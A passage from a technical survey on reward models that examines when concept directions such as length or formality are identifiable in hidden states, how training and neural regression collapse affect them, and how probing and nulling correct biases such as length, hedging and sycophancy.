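*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory doesn't apply directly here, because one network scores all prompts and answers. The shared network links comparisons with similar features, and *ResponseRank* concludes that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. For length, the data therefore need pairs that differ in length but not in correctness. Without them, even w·v depends on how the network generalises.

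Real choices may not fit any scalar reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test. A Bradley–Terry reward exists only if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every closed loop of answers. If the log-odds are 1 for answer a over b and 1 for b over c, a scalar reward needs log-odds of 2 for a over c. But if annotators give half as much attention to comparing a with c, those log-odds shrink to 1, the sum around the loop is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and no reward fits exactly. Engineers still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such choices, and the resulting compromise can reverse the ranking that careful annotators would give.

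The loop test can't detect a consistent bias, such as a length bias. If annotators always favour concise answers by the same amount, a scalar reward reproduces their choices perfectly, and we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the preference is a habit or a considered judgement.

### Four answers and two reward models

Two reward models can give the same rewards but have different hidden states. For example, suppose a prompt has four answers, one for each combination of quality q = ±1 and formality f = ±1. Model A's hidden state is (q, f), and model B's is (q, qf). Both have output weights w = (1, 0), so both give reward q.

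| Answer | q | f | Reward | h in model A | h in model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, formal | +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Good, informal | +1 | −1 | +1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Poor, formal | −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Poor, informal | −1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both models prefer good answers to poor ones with the same probability and are indifferent between answers of equal quality, so they agree on every preference. In model A, the second coordinate encodes formality. In model B, the formal answers are at two opposite corners of a square and the informal answers are at the other two.

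As with the opposite quadrants in the previous section, no linear probe can separate the formal corners from the informal ones. A probe's values at the two formal corners have the same sum as its values at the two informal corners, so one pair can't be positive and the other negative. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four corners correctly. The two coordinates still determine f, since their product is q × qf = f.

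The usual tools fail on model B in different ways:

- The difference of means between formal and informal answers is the zero vector, because both averages are (0, 0).
- A probe trained and tested only on good answers is perfect, and it gets every poor answer wrong.
- Adding (0, 2) to the state of a good informal answer moves it exactly to the good formal one. Adding the same vector to a poor informal answer moves it away from the poor formal one.

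A team that tested a formality probe only on correct answers would therefore find a clean direction and miss the reversal. The team would see the reversal if it tested the probe separately at each quality level.

The preferences are no reason to favour A over B, so accurate preferences are no evidence against B. The example doesn't show that real reward models look like B, because that depends on the network's starting weights and how it was trained.

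A second linear output can rule out model B. Suppose the network must also report formality, as v·h. In model A, v = (0, 1) works. In model B, v must also be (0, 1) to fit the good answers, but it then gives −f on the poor answers, so B can't produce the second output. In any model with two-dimensional hidden states that reproduces both outputs, the hidden states must be an invertible linear map of (q, f), so a linear probe for formality works in all such models.

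### How more outputs restore the guarantee

An output that measures formality directly gives formality a direction almost by definition. Several outputs together can also determine concepts that none of them measures alone. For example, if one reward is q + f and another is q − f, where f is formality and q is another concept, then half their difference is f.

Lachapelle and colleagues treat this case in general, with many tasks sharing one encoder and each task having its own linear head. In addition to the requirement on η, they assume that d inputs have linearly independent true representations and that d rows, taken from any of the tasks' true weight matrices, are linearly independent. Stacking those rows gives an invertible matrix, so the earlier proof still applies. Any learned encoder of width d that fits all the tasks perfectly therefore equals the true one up to an invertible linear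 map. The variables may be correlated, which matters for reward models because length and correctness often are.

*Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) notes that covering d dimensions takes at least d source tasks when every task uses a linear predictor with one output, which agrees with the table. It also shows that a single classification problem with many classes can be diverse enough by itself.

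An invertible linear map can still mix the variables, so that one coordinate of h holds some quality and some formality. A probe can undo this mixing. Lachapelle and colleagues also remove it from the hidden states themselves when each task depends on few variables. Suppose some tasks use only q and others only f, so each needs one nonzero weight. If we rotate the hidden states by 45 degrees, every task needs two. Requiring weights as sparse as the true ones therefore rules out the rotation. The full theorem assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that, for each variable, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others.

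They tested this on images of simple 3D scenes with known factors such as shape and colour. Each task's label was a sparse weighted sum of the factors plus noise. Every method recovered the factors up to a linear map, except under very large penalties on the weights. With a suitable sparsity penalty, training also recovered the individual factors, even when they were strongly correlated. A rival method that assumes independent factors did much worse when the factors were strongly correlated. The labels satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, so the experiment shows that training can find the solution but not that natural tasks satisfy those assumptions.

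Sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one input, can also help when there are fewer outputs than concepts. Zhou and Klindt prove that a sparse decoder can recover all the concepts from the part of h that affects the output, provided that no two sparse combinations produce the same reading. This requires the head's rank R to be at least twice the number of concepts active at once. A head with 19 objectives could therefore separate at most nine active concepts, and a head with a single reward can't separate even one from the rest.

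In their simulations, ordinary linear regression recovered only about R/n of the variance of n concepts, while a sparse decoder with access to the labelled concepts recovered nearly all of it. Without labels, dictionary learning (the method that sparse autoencoders approximate with a network) reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true concepts when one was active at a time, and a lower correlation when more than one was. So even when the outputs constrain a concept, a linear probe may not be the right tool to read it.

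### Annotators as separate outputs

A reward model could get more outputs by predicting each annotator's reward separately. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, adapt the many-task result to this setting. In their model, n latent variables Z describe a prompt and answer, and annotator k gives the reward

R_k = W^(k) Z + noise,

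where the row vector W^(k) may be zero for variables that this annotator doesn't care about. A central step of the proof shows that annotators with n linearly independent reward vectors determine all of Z up to an invertible linear map. The theorem itself concludes only that we can recover the variables that every annotator uses. For linear probes, the intermediate step is the more useful result, so it is worth asking whether real preference data meet its assumptions.

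The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in the latent variables. Some annotators may like formality in a good answer but find it pompous in a poor one, so their reward contains the product qf. The theorem would then guarantee a direction for qf, as in model B, but not for f. It recovers whichever variables make the rewards linear, and these need not be the concepts a person would name.

Having n independent reward vectors is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The paper illustrates its setting with two annotators and five latent variables, but this step would need at least five annotators. The step also assumes that the learned representation has exactly n dimensions. Using a hidden state of width 4,096 directly would require 4,096 annotators with independent tastes; the alternative is to place a much narrower layer before the reward heads. If annotators largely agree, their vectors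 are nearly parallel, and small errors in the rewards become large errors in the recovered variables.

Standard training pools the annotators' choices and fits one reward, so W has one row even if a thousand people with different tastes contributed. To benefit from the theorem, a team would need to record who made each choice and train a separate head for each person or group.

The answers must also vary enough that n of them have linearly independent latent vectors. A large, mixed dataset should come closest to meeting this condition. If two concepts always occur together, for instance if every padded answer is also formal, the condition fails and the dataset can't determine separate directions for them.

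Next, the noise model. Two different mean rewards must produce different distributions, which holds for Gaussian noise of fixed variance. But Ng and colleagues assume that we observe each noisy reward as a number, whereas most preference data record only which answer someone chose. We can adapt the step to choices with the same algebra. If two models agree on the Bradley–Terry preferences of n annotators with independent weight vectors, stacking the equations gives

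h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) = A (h′(x, y₁) − h′(x, y₂)),

and therefore h(x, y) = A h′(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is now a vector. The condition on variation then applies to differences between answers to the same prompt. Choices can thus determine directions for concepts that vary between such answers, including length, but not for concepts that vary only between prompts, such as the topic of the question. A probe fitted to within-prompt differences is the one with a guarantee.

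The full theorem on shared variables also assumes that, for any fixed nonzero combination of variables, an annotator drawn at random from those who care about the same variables has zero probability of giving that combination a weight of zero. A finite group can't satisfy this if any member cares about two or more variables. For example, an annotator with weights (2, 1) gives the combination (1, −2) a weight of zero. The assumption therefore describes an infinite population whose tastes vary continuously.

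To conclude that the shared variables are the legitimate ones, Ng and colleagues also assume that every annotator uses all the legitimate variables and that no spurious variable influences every annotator. Length could easily violate the second assumption. If every annotator favours longer answers at least slightly, the method keeps length as a shared value. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor common to all annotators is indistinguishable from a true one.

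The experiments test a different theorem, which applies when the bias is known and measured, as length could be. The theorem divides the latent variables into those that depend on the bias and those that don't. If the distribution of the dependent variables changes enough with the bias, we can recover the independent ones up to an invertible transformation. That transformation may be nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Keeping only the independent variables could also discard quality, because quality depends on length if better answers tend to be longer in the data.

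On synthetic data, nonlinear regressions predicting the true variables from the recovered ones, and the reverse, had an average R² of 0.83. Ng and colleagues also built a text dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied the preferred answer in training, and weakened that link to varying degrees at test time. Their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model and 49% for random scores. On shoe reviews where mentions of colour or size predicted the sentiment during training, the worst accuracies were 60%, 31% and 49%, in the same order.

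The method clearly reduced the reliance on these cues, although its worst accuracy was still not far above chance. In the shoe-review task, a reward model trained on the recovered independent variables had a worst accuracy of 60%, against 55% for one trained on all the recovered variables. None of these experiments used separate rewards from several annotators, so they don't show whether real annotators differ enough to determine more than a few directions.

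## What training toward a score keeps and what it erases

Two networks can give the same reward as each other for every answer even though only one has a direction for formality, as models A and B did in the previous section. Whether a trained network has this direction depends on its initial weights and on how training changes them.

### What a reward model starts with

Minimising the preference loss doesn't require changing most of the concept directions that a reward model takes over from its language model. Take one comparison, with final hidden states h₊ for the chosen answer and h₋ for the rejected one. The gradients of the Bradley–Terry loss L are

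∂L/∂h₊ = −g w and ∂L/∂h₋ = g w, with g = σ(w·h₋ − w·h₊).

Here g is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. The loss pushes h₊ along w and h₋ the opposite way, with no push orthogonal to w. Hidden states can still change in orthogonal directions because all answers pass through the same weights, so an update that moves one hidden state along w may move another orthogonally to it. But erasing a length direction orthogonal to w doesn't lower the loss.

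Training is also short, commonly one or two passes over the data. *CRISP* (2026) trains reward models to judge whether answers are culturally appropriate. It adds a randomly initialized linear head to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, then trains all the weights for two passes at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. Some teams freeze the pretrained weights instead. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong reward models made from a frozen vision-language network and a linear head. Freezing the network keeps h identical before and after training, so every concept direction survives unchanged.

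When the other weights are trained too, a randomly initialised reward head is a risk because the first updates push hidden states along an arbitrary vector. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) warns that this can distort pretrained features. It proposes keeping the language-model head alongside the reward head and minimising (1 − α)L_reward + αL_reg, where L_reg is a text-generation loss. This also puts a next-token softmax back on the same hidden states, so the two heads together can again determine up to d directions.

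### Evidence of inheritance

The best evidence that pretraining still influences reward models comes from their scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion, such as "love", lower. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations), and the same split appeared in the next-token probabilities of the underlying language models.

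Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same 77,000 comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without ever closing. In runs with different amounts of data, reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a Qwen-based model still differed from the other two after 100,000. A pair of reward models that had kept their language-model heads, as in the remedy above, showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

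Since the data and settings were identical, the difference almost certainly comes from the pretrained weights. But Christian and colleagues measured scores, not hidden states, so we can't tell whether what survived training is a linear direction. They leave the mechanism to future interpretability work.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, come closest to comparing the inside of a network before and after reward training. They trained Qwen3 models as reward models on 95,017 comparisons, froze them, and fitted five linear probes to ratings of accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. They ranked answers by the average of the five. As a control, they fitted the same probes to Qwen3 without reward training. Mean accuracy on four benchmarks was higher with reward training, at 66.02% compared with 64.68% for the 4-billion-parameter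 model and 68.06% compared with 66.00% for the 8-billion one.

So most of what the probes use was there before reward training and remained afterward. But the comparison is coarse. It pools five concepts and counts how often the better answer wins, so one concept could have become harder to read while another became easier.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for whether a prompt looks like a test across training stages of Olmo, an open family of language models. The directions after instruction tuning, preference training and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other. Their cosine with the direction in the purely pretrained model was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Preference training therefore barely changed this direction, but these models kept their softmax heads throughout.

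No published study appears to have probed one named concept, such as length, in the same network before and after it became a reward model. That comparison would settle whether the concept's direction survives the training, and it takes little compute for a team with access to the starting model. The team would fit a length probe at one layer of the language model, test it unchanged at the same layer of the reward model, and then fit a new probe there. If the old probe still works, the direction has stayed in place, and if only the new one works, it has moved. If neither works, that layer no longer encodes length, or no longer encodes it linearly. Cosines between the old and new directions are more informative here than between two separately trained models, because fine-tuning starts from the language model's coordinates.

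### Collapse onto a line

Training a network for a long time to predict a few numbers can remove almost all other information from its last layer. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict n numbers through a linear head, Wh + b, and found that three conditions emerged together. They call this pattern neural regression collapse, after a similar one in classifiers.

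1. The hidden states, rescaled to length 1, fall onto the n-dimensional subspace spanned by their own first n principal components.
2. They also fall onto the subspace spanned by the n rows of W.
3. The matrix WWᵀ, which records the lengths of those rows and the angles between them, becomes proportional to Σ^½ − γ^½ I. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets, I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive constant smaller than Σ's smallest eigenvalue. If the targets are uncorrelated, the rows end up at right angles.

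With one target, the first two conditions put all the hidden states on a line along w. The third is trivial because there is only one row, so there are no angles between rows.

To explain the pattern, Andriopoulos and colleagues treat each hidden state as a variable that training can set freely, subject to a penalty on its size. For one target, we minimise the average over examples of

½(w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + ½λ‖hᵢ‖²,

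plus a penalty on w. Write hᵢ = aᵢw + eᵢ, with eᵢ orthogonal to w. The prediction depends on aᵢ alone, whereas ‖hᵢ‖² = aᵢ²‖w‖² + ‖eᵢ‖². Any nonzero eᵢ raises the penalty and improves nothing, so at the minimum every eᵢ is zero. If λ = 0, eᵢ costs nothing and the hidden states needn't collapse. The step from the penalty to eᵢ = 0 doesn't use the squared error. It works for any loss that depends on h only through w·h, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

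Suppose a network that guesses people's ages from photographs has collapsed completely. Its last layer then holds only the guessed age, and a probe for gender could only use any correlation between age and gender in the photographs. In a collapsed reward model, a length probe would likewise be measuring the reward, though it might look quite accurate if long answers tend to score high. The difference of means between padded and concise answers would be parallel to w, and removing that direction would give every answer the same score.

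In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) looked for the same pattern in earlier layers. Together, the two studies cover robot control (Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper), simulated driving (CARLA), age estimation from faces (UTKFace) and program running times on graphics chips (SGEMM).

| Dataset | Numbers to predict | Examples, Andriopoulos and colleagues | Examples, Rangamani and Unal |
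| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 3 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| CARLA, speed only | 1 | 600,000 | – |
| CARLA, speed and steering | 2 | 600,000 | 50,000 |
| UTKFace | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| SGEMM | 4 | – | 240,000 |

Andriopoulos and colleagues trained four-layer networks 256 units wide on the robot datasets and standard image networks on the driving and face datasets. The collapse occurred on all six datasets, with little or no variance left outside the first n principal components. The size penalty in these networks was weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce all three conditions.

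Rangamani and Unal call a layer collapsed if nearly all the variance of its hidden states lies in as many dimensions as there are targets. In the collapsed layers, the hidden states also lined up with the targets, the next weight matrix took its input from the same few dimensions, and a linear map from the layer predicted the targets about as well as the whole network did. Collapse occurred in several layers near the output but not in earlier ones, and it again required weight decay.

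They also trained networks on targets with fewer independent dimensions than outputs. For example, the four running times in SGEMM are so closely related that they should amount to one number. Collapsed networks learned this smaller number of dimensions. A reward model with 19 closely related objectives might therefore keep far fewer than 19 directions under the same pressure.

### Whether reward models get that far

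Weight decay, the pressure that causes collapse, has very little effect in ordinary reward-model training. At each step, AdamW, the usual optimiser, shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. Christian and colleagues' main run lasted about 9,600 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With a common coefficient of 0.01, weight decay would shrink the weights by about 0.1% over a run of that length.

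Christian et al. and Wang et al. also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Any weight decay then shrinks the correction, which pulls the network back toward the pretrained model.

Nobody seems to have measured collapse in a reward model, but two published results count against complete collapse. If last-layer hidden states lay on a line, probes could only order answers by their position on it, and would do little better than the reward itself. Wang and colleagues' probes reached 65.18% and 67.88% for the two model sizes when they read only the last layer, while the reward models' own scores reached 61.25% and 62.46%. This isn't conclusive, because the probes also read an average over all the answer's tokens, which the reward head doesn't use. Wang and colleagues also rescaled every coordinate, so the probes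 could have picked up small variations that remained after training.

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, including verbosity and formality. In Skywork-Reward, a Llama-based model that outputs a single score, their cosines with w ranged from 0.245 to 0.340. In ArmoRM, where w is the average of the 19 weight vectors, none exceeded 0.080. If the directions had fully collapsed onto w, each cosine would be 1 or −1. But some directions in Skywork-Reward overlap considerably: those for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with each other. We can't tell whether training made them more similar without the same measurements from the starting language model.

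A typical fine-tuned reward model is therefore probably far from full collapse, and most at risk in its last few layers. The risk should be higher if the network is small and trained from scratch, or if training uses many passes over the data or strong weight decay. A team can check by computing the share of activation variance outside the first principal component at each layer before and after reward training.

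### Exact solutions for simple networks

Even if a concept survives training, it may have different directions in different contexts. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how gradient descent affects this in a simple network. They define abstraction, α, as the cosine between a concept's difference vectors in two contexts. The formality vectors among good answers and among poor answers are identical in model A, so α = 1, but point in opposite directions in model B, so α = −1.

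Abstraction, measured here by α, largely determines whether a probe transfers. Suppose a probe learns to separate squares from circles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. Its error rate on the blue shapes is approximately Φ(−αD/2), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. D is the distance between the blue squares' average and the blue circles' average, divided by the spread of the blue shapes' scores on the probe. With D = 4, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

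The solvable network has two linear layers and two concepts with values ±1, with all four combinations equally common. Yang and colleagues split the variation in the hidden states into a part for each concept and a part for their product. If λₘ is the strength of part m, then

dλₘ/dt = 2γ λₘ Xₘ Yₘ / (1 + γλₘ)²,

where Xₘ and Yₘ are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and in the targets, and 1/γ is the size of a penalty on the output weights. Let ν be the strength of the product divided by the strength of the concept, with ν_X for the inputs and ν_Y for the targets. At the end of training,

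α = (1 − √(ν_X ν_Y)) / (1 + √(ν_X ν_Y)).

If the product is as strong as the concept in the inputs (ν_X = 1) and a quarter as strong in the targets (ν_Y = ¼), α ends at one third. If the targets don't contain the product, α ends at 1 regardless of the inputs.

These solutions cover squared error with a penalty on the output weights, but not the Bradley–Terry loss or the softmax's cross-entropy. They also assume that the two concepts and their product change the targets in orthogonal directions, which rules out most scalar rewards. For example, in the reward q + 0.5f, where q is quality and f is formality, the components are 1 and 0.5, and two nonzero numbers can't be orthogonal.

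A score that depends on quality alone does satisfy the assumption, so we can apply the first equation to formality. The targets contain neither f nor the product qf, so both have Yₘ = 0 and their strengths in the hidden states never change. A network therefore keeps the arrangement of formality it starts with, whether that is model A's or model B's. The quality part grows, so formality's share of the total variance shrinks. The loss has no penalty on the first layer's weights, which fits the finding that networks don't collapse without weight decay.

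Real networks follow this pattern less closely. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of 3D shapes, α didn't rise steadily and settled well below 1. They also proved that two common nonlinearities weaken abstraction, so concept vectors are less consistent just after the nonlinearity than just before it. In networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, so a score would have even less influence over which concepts end up linear.

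### A language model as its own reward model

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests what the scalar head contributes by comparing explicit reward models, which score an answer as w·h, with implicit ones. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same preference comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss.

The implicit reward comes from the formula for ideal reinforcement learning. If π_ref is the starting language model, the ideal chatbot for a reward r is

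π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to x, so it cancels when two answers are compared. The rest is the implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular substitute for a separate reward model, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss to train a language model π directly on preferences.

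The implicit reward is not linear in the hidden states. Let h_k be the final hidden state just before the k-th token of the answer. Then

log π(y | x) = Σ_k [u_{y_k}·h_k − log Σ_v exp(u_v·h_k)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. The first term in the brackets is linear in h_k, although its weight vector changes from token to token. The second, the normalising term, is curved. With a one-dimensional hidden state and two tokens whose weights are 1 and −1, the log-probability of the first token is −0.69 at h = 0, −0.13 at h = 1 and −0.02 at h = 2. The first unit of steering adds 0.57 and the second only 0.11.

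The normalising terms of two complete answers don't cancel as they do for two next tokens, because after the first token where the answers differ, the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text. An implicit reward model therefore has no fixed reward direction w, so tools that project onto w don't apply to it.

On the other hand, under the diversity condition, an implicit reward model's preferences over all pairs of answers determine all d directions in its final hidden states, whereas an explicit model's determine only one. Suppose two implicit models share π_ref and β and assign the same preference probability to every pair of answers. Their rewards then differ only by an amount c(x) for each prompt, and because probabilities must sum to 1, their answer probabilities are identical. The diversity condition then implies that their final hidden states are related by an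 invertible linear map.

### Which kind generalises better

One might expect the implicit model to generalise better, but with reworded answers it does much worse. Razin and colleagues explain this by following a single training step with the hidden states frozen. In the explicit model, the step adds ηg(h₊ − h₋) to w, where η is the learning rate and g is as before. The reward of some other answer with hidden state h̄ therefore changes by

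ηg h̄·(h₊ − h₋).

The reward rises if h̄ is more aligned with the chosen answer's hidden state than with the rejected one's, regardless of the words used. If pretraining gave paraphrases similar hidden states, their rewards change similarly.

In the implicit model, the step changes the token weights instead. Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes", the rejected one is "No", and the current probabilities are 0.5 for "Yes", 0.3 for "Sure", 0.1 for "No" and 0.1 for "Nope". The step raises the score of "Yes" by some small δ and lowers the score of "No" by δ. The scores of "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, but the normalising term grows by (0.5 − 0.1)δ, so both their log-probabilities fall by 0.4δ. The reward for "Sure" therefore falls as much as the reward for "Nope", even though "Sure" means the same as the chosen answer.

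Razin and colleagues proved the general version for frozen hidden states and one-token answers. An implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training, however well the hidden states are organised. An explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly whenever the widest-margin separator of the training data does.

The experiments trained all the weights and used longer answers. In the simplest experiment, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of model learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models scored 100% and implicit ones about 2%. Chance is 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrase. The widest-margin separator for the original answers' hidden states also correctly ranked every paraphrased pair in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in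 the base models. So these networks have a direction for agreement that doesn't depend on the wording, and the explicit head could use it.

In the larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons, or on RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. The reworded tests used paraphrases and French and Spanish translations for chat, and another collection of answers for maths.

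| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Other maths answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against a common alternative explanation that it has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this with a task where correct answers are easy to recognise but hard to write. The task was to find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models (98.0%), but produced no correct routes.

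Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of reward model, whose reward is the probability the language model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether an answer is good. This model has a softmax head but generalises much as the explicit models do, so the softmax does not explain why the implicit models generalise worse. They do so because their reward is built from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

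The explicit models' advantage doesn't extend to new subjects. After training on chat, they did worse than the implicit models on maths and code, and after training on maths, both kinds scored close to chance on chat and code. A reward direction that works in one domain can be nearly useless in another, even when the pretrained network is the same. A length direction found on maths questions is therefore worth testing again on the other prompts the reward model will score.

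## Finding concept directions in a reward model with probes

The output head and the training loss don't tell us whether a particular reward model has a direction for length, so we have to look for one. The procedure needs a few hundred pairs of texts:

1. Write contrast pairs, meaning two answers to one question that differ in a single concept.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and keep h, the final hidden state of its last token.
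3. Compute the difference of means, rescaled to length 1, and call it p.
4. Compute p·h on held-out pairs, preferably from another dataset, and check that it separates them better than a random direction does.
5. Null p, fit a new probe to the edited hidden states, and see whether it can still read the concept.

The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher reading than a random one without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) applies a strict version of step 4 to language models, testing each dataset with a direction averaged from all the other datasets. The averaged direction beat a random one in all 116 tests, with mean AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model.

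Step 5 can be misleading if the new probe uses the same kind of examples. The entire difference between the two averages lies along p, so nulling p makes the averages equal. The best least-squares or logistic probe on those examples then has all-zero weights. This happens even with random labels, and nearly holds for fresh examples from the same source. A failed probe is informative only if the probe uses a different kind of text, such as travel questions when p was fitted on maths.

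### Separability in five reward models

Fein and colleagues studied five reward models. Three come from the Skywork series, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and on Qwen3 models of 8 and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the last is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller network. They wrote contrast pairs for four biases:

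- Length: the padded and concise correct answers to maths questions described earlier.
- Uncertainty: an answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and one that begins "The answer is".
- Position: the same correct answer, listed in different places among the options.
- Sycophancy: the user offers a guess, and the reply either agrees with it or gives another answer.

For the fifth bias, model style, they measured the probability a given language model assigns to an answer, compared with the median for nine other models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.37.

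They used iterative nullspace projection to see how many directions each bias occupies. This method fits a logistic probe, removes the probe's direction from the hidden states and then fits another. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models.

| What the probe separates | AUC at the start | AUC after removing one direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padded from concise answers | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
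| Hedged from direct answers | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Positions of the correct option | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Model styles | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user from agreeing with a right one | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

In the AllenAI model, removing one direction lowered the AUC for length from 0.996 to 0.509, so a second linear probe did little better than chance. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. Fein and colleagues attribute the remainder to a length representation with several directions. It could also remain because their method removes the probe vector. In the earlier example with length and correctness, removing the probe vector left half the length bias in place even though length had only one representation vector. Nulling the difference of means and then probing pairs on other subjects would help decide between the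 two explanations.

Fein and colleagues divide the biases into simple ones (length, uncertainty and position), which a linear edit can correct, and complex ones (sycophancy and style), which are hard to correct this way. The table doesn't support this division very well for style, though sycophancy is more complicated. After one direction was removed, the AUC for style was below 0.54 in four of the five models, about the same as for position.

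### What nulling does to the scores

With a linear head, nulling p changes the reward from r to

r − (w·p)(p·h).

If p is orthogonal to w, nulling p doesn't change the score, however well p separates the pairs. The formula also shows that removing p from w would give the same scores. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head instead of the hidden state.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues counted how often each model scored a correct maths answer, either concise or padded, above an incorrect one of ordinary length. A model with no length bias should do equally well in both cases.

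| Reward model | Concise | Concise, after nulling | Padded | Padded, after nulling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa scored padded answers higher, and its 83.7% accuracy came from length alone, since it was at chance on concise answers. The four newer models scored padded answers lower, and nulling removed most of that penalty in three of them. It made little difference in Skywork-Llama-8B, even though a probe could separate padded from concise answers almost perfectly (AUC 0.999). Nulling equalises the average scores of padded and concise answers on the pairs used to fit p, but an individual padded answer can still score below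 the incorrect one, so some of the accuracy gap can remain.

Before nulling, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points. After nulling, the effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. But nulling also weakened a useful preference for stating correct answers directly. On multiple-choice maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B answered correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version 100% of the time before nulling and 60% afterwards. On questions it got wrong, the rate fell from 100% to 51%, so the edited model favoured directness slightly more on questions it answered correctly.

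The results for position were less consistent. On the same maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed near 7.6.

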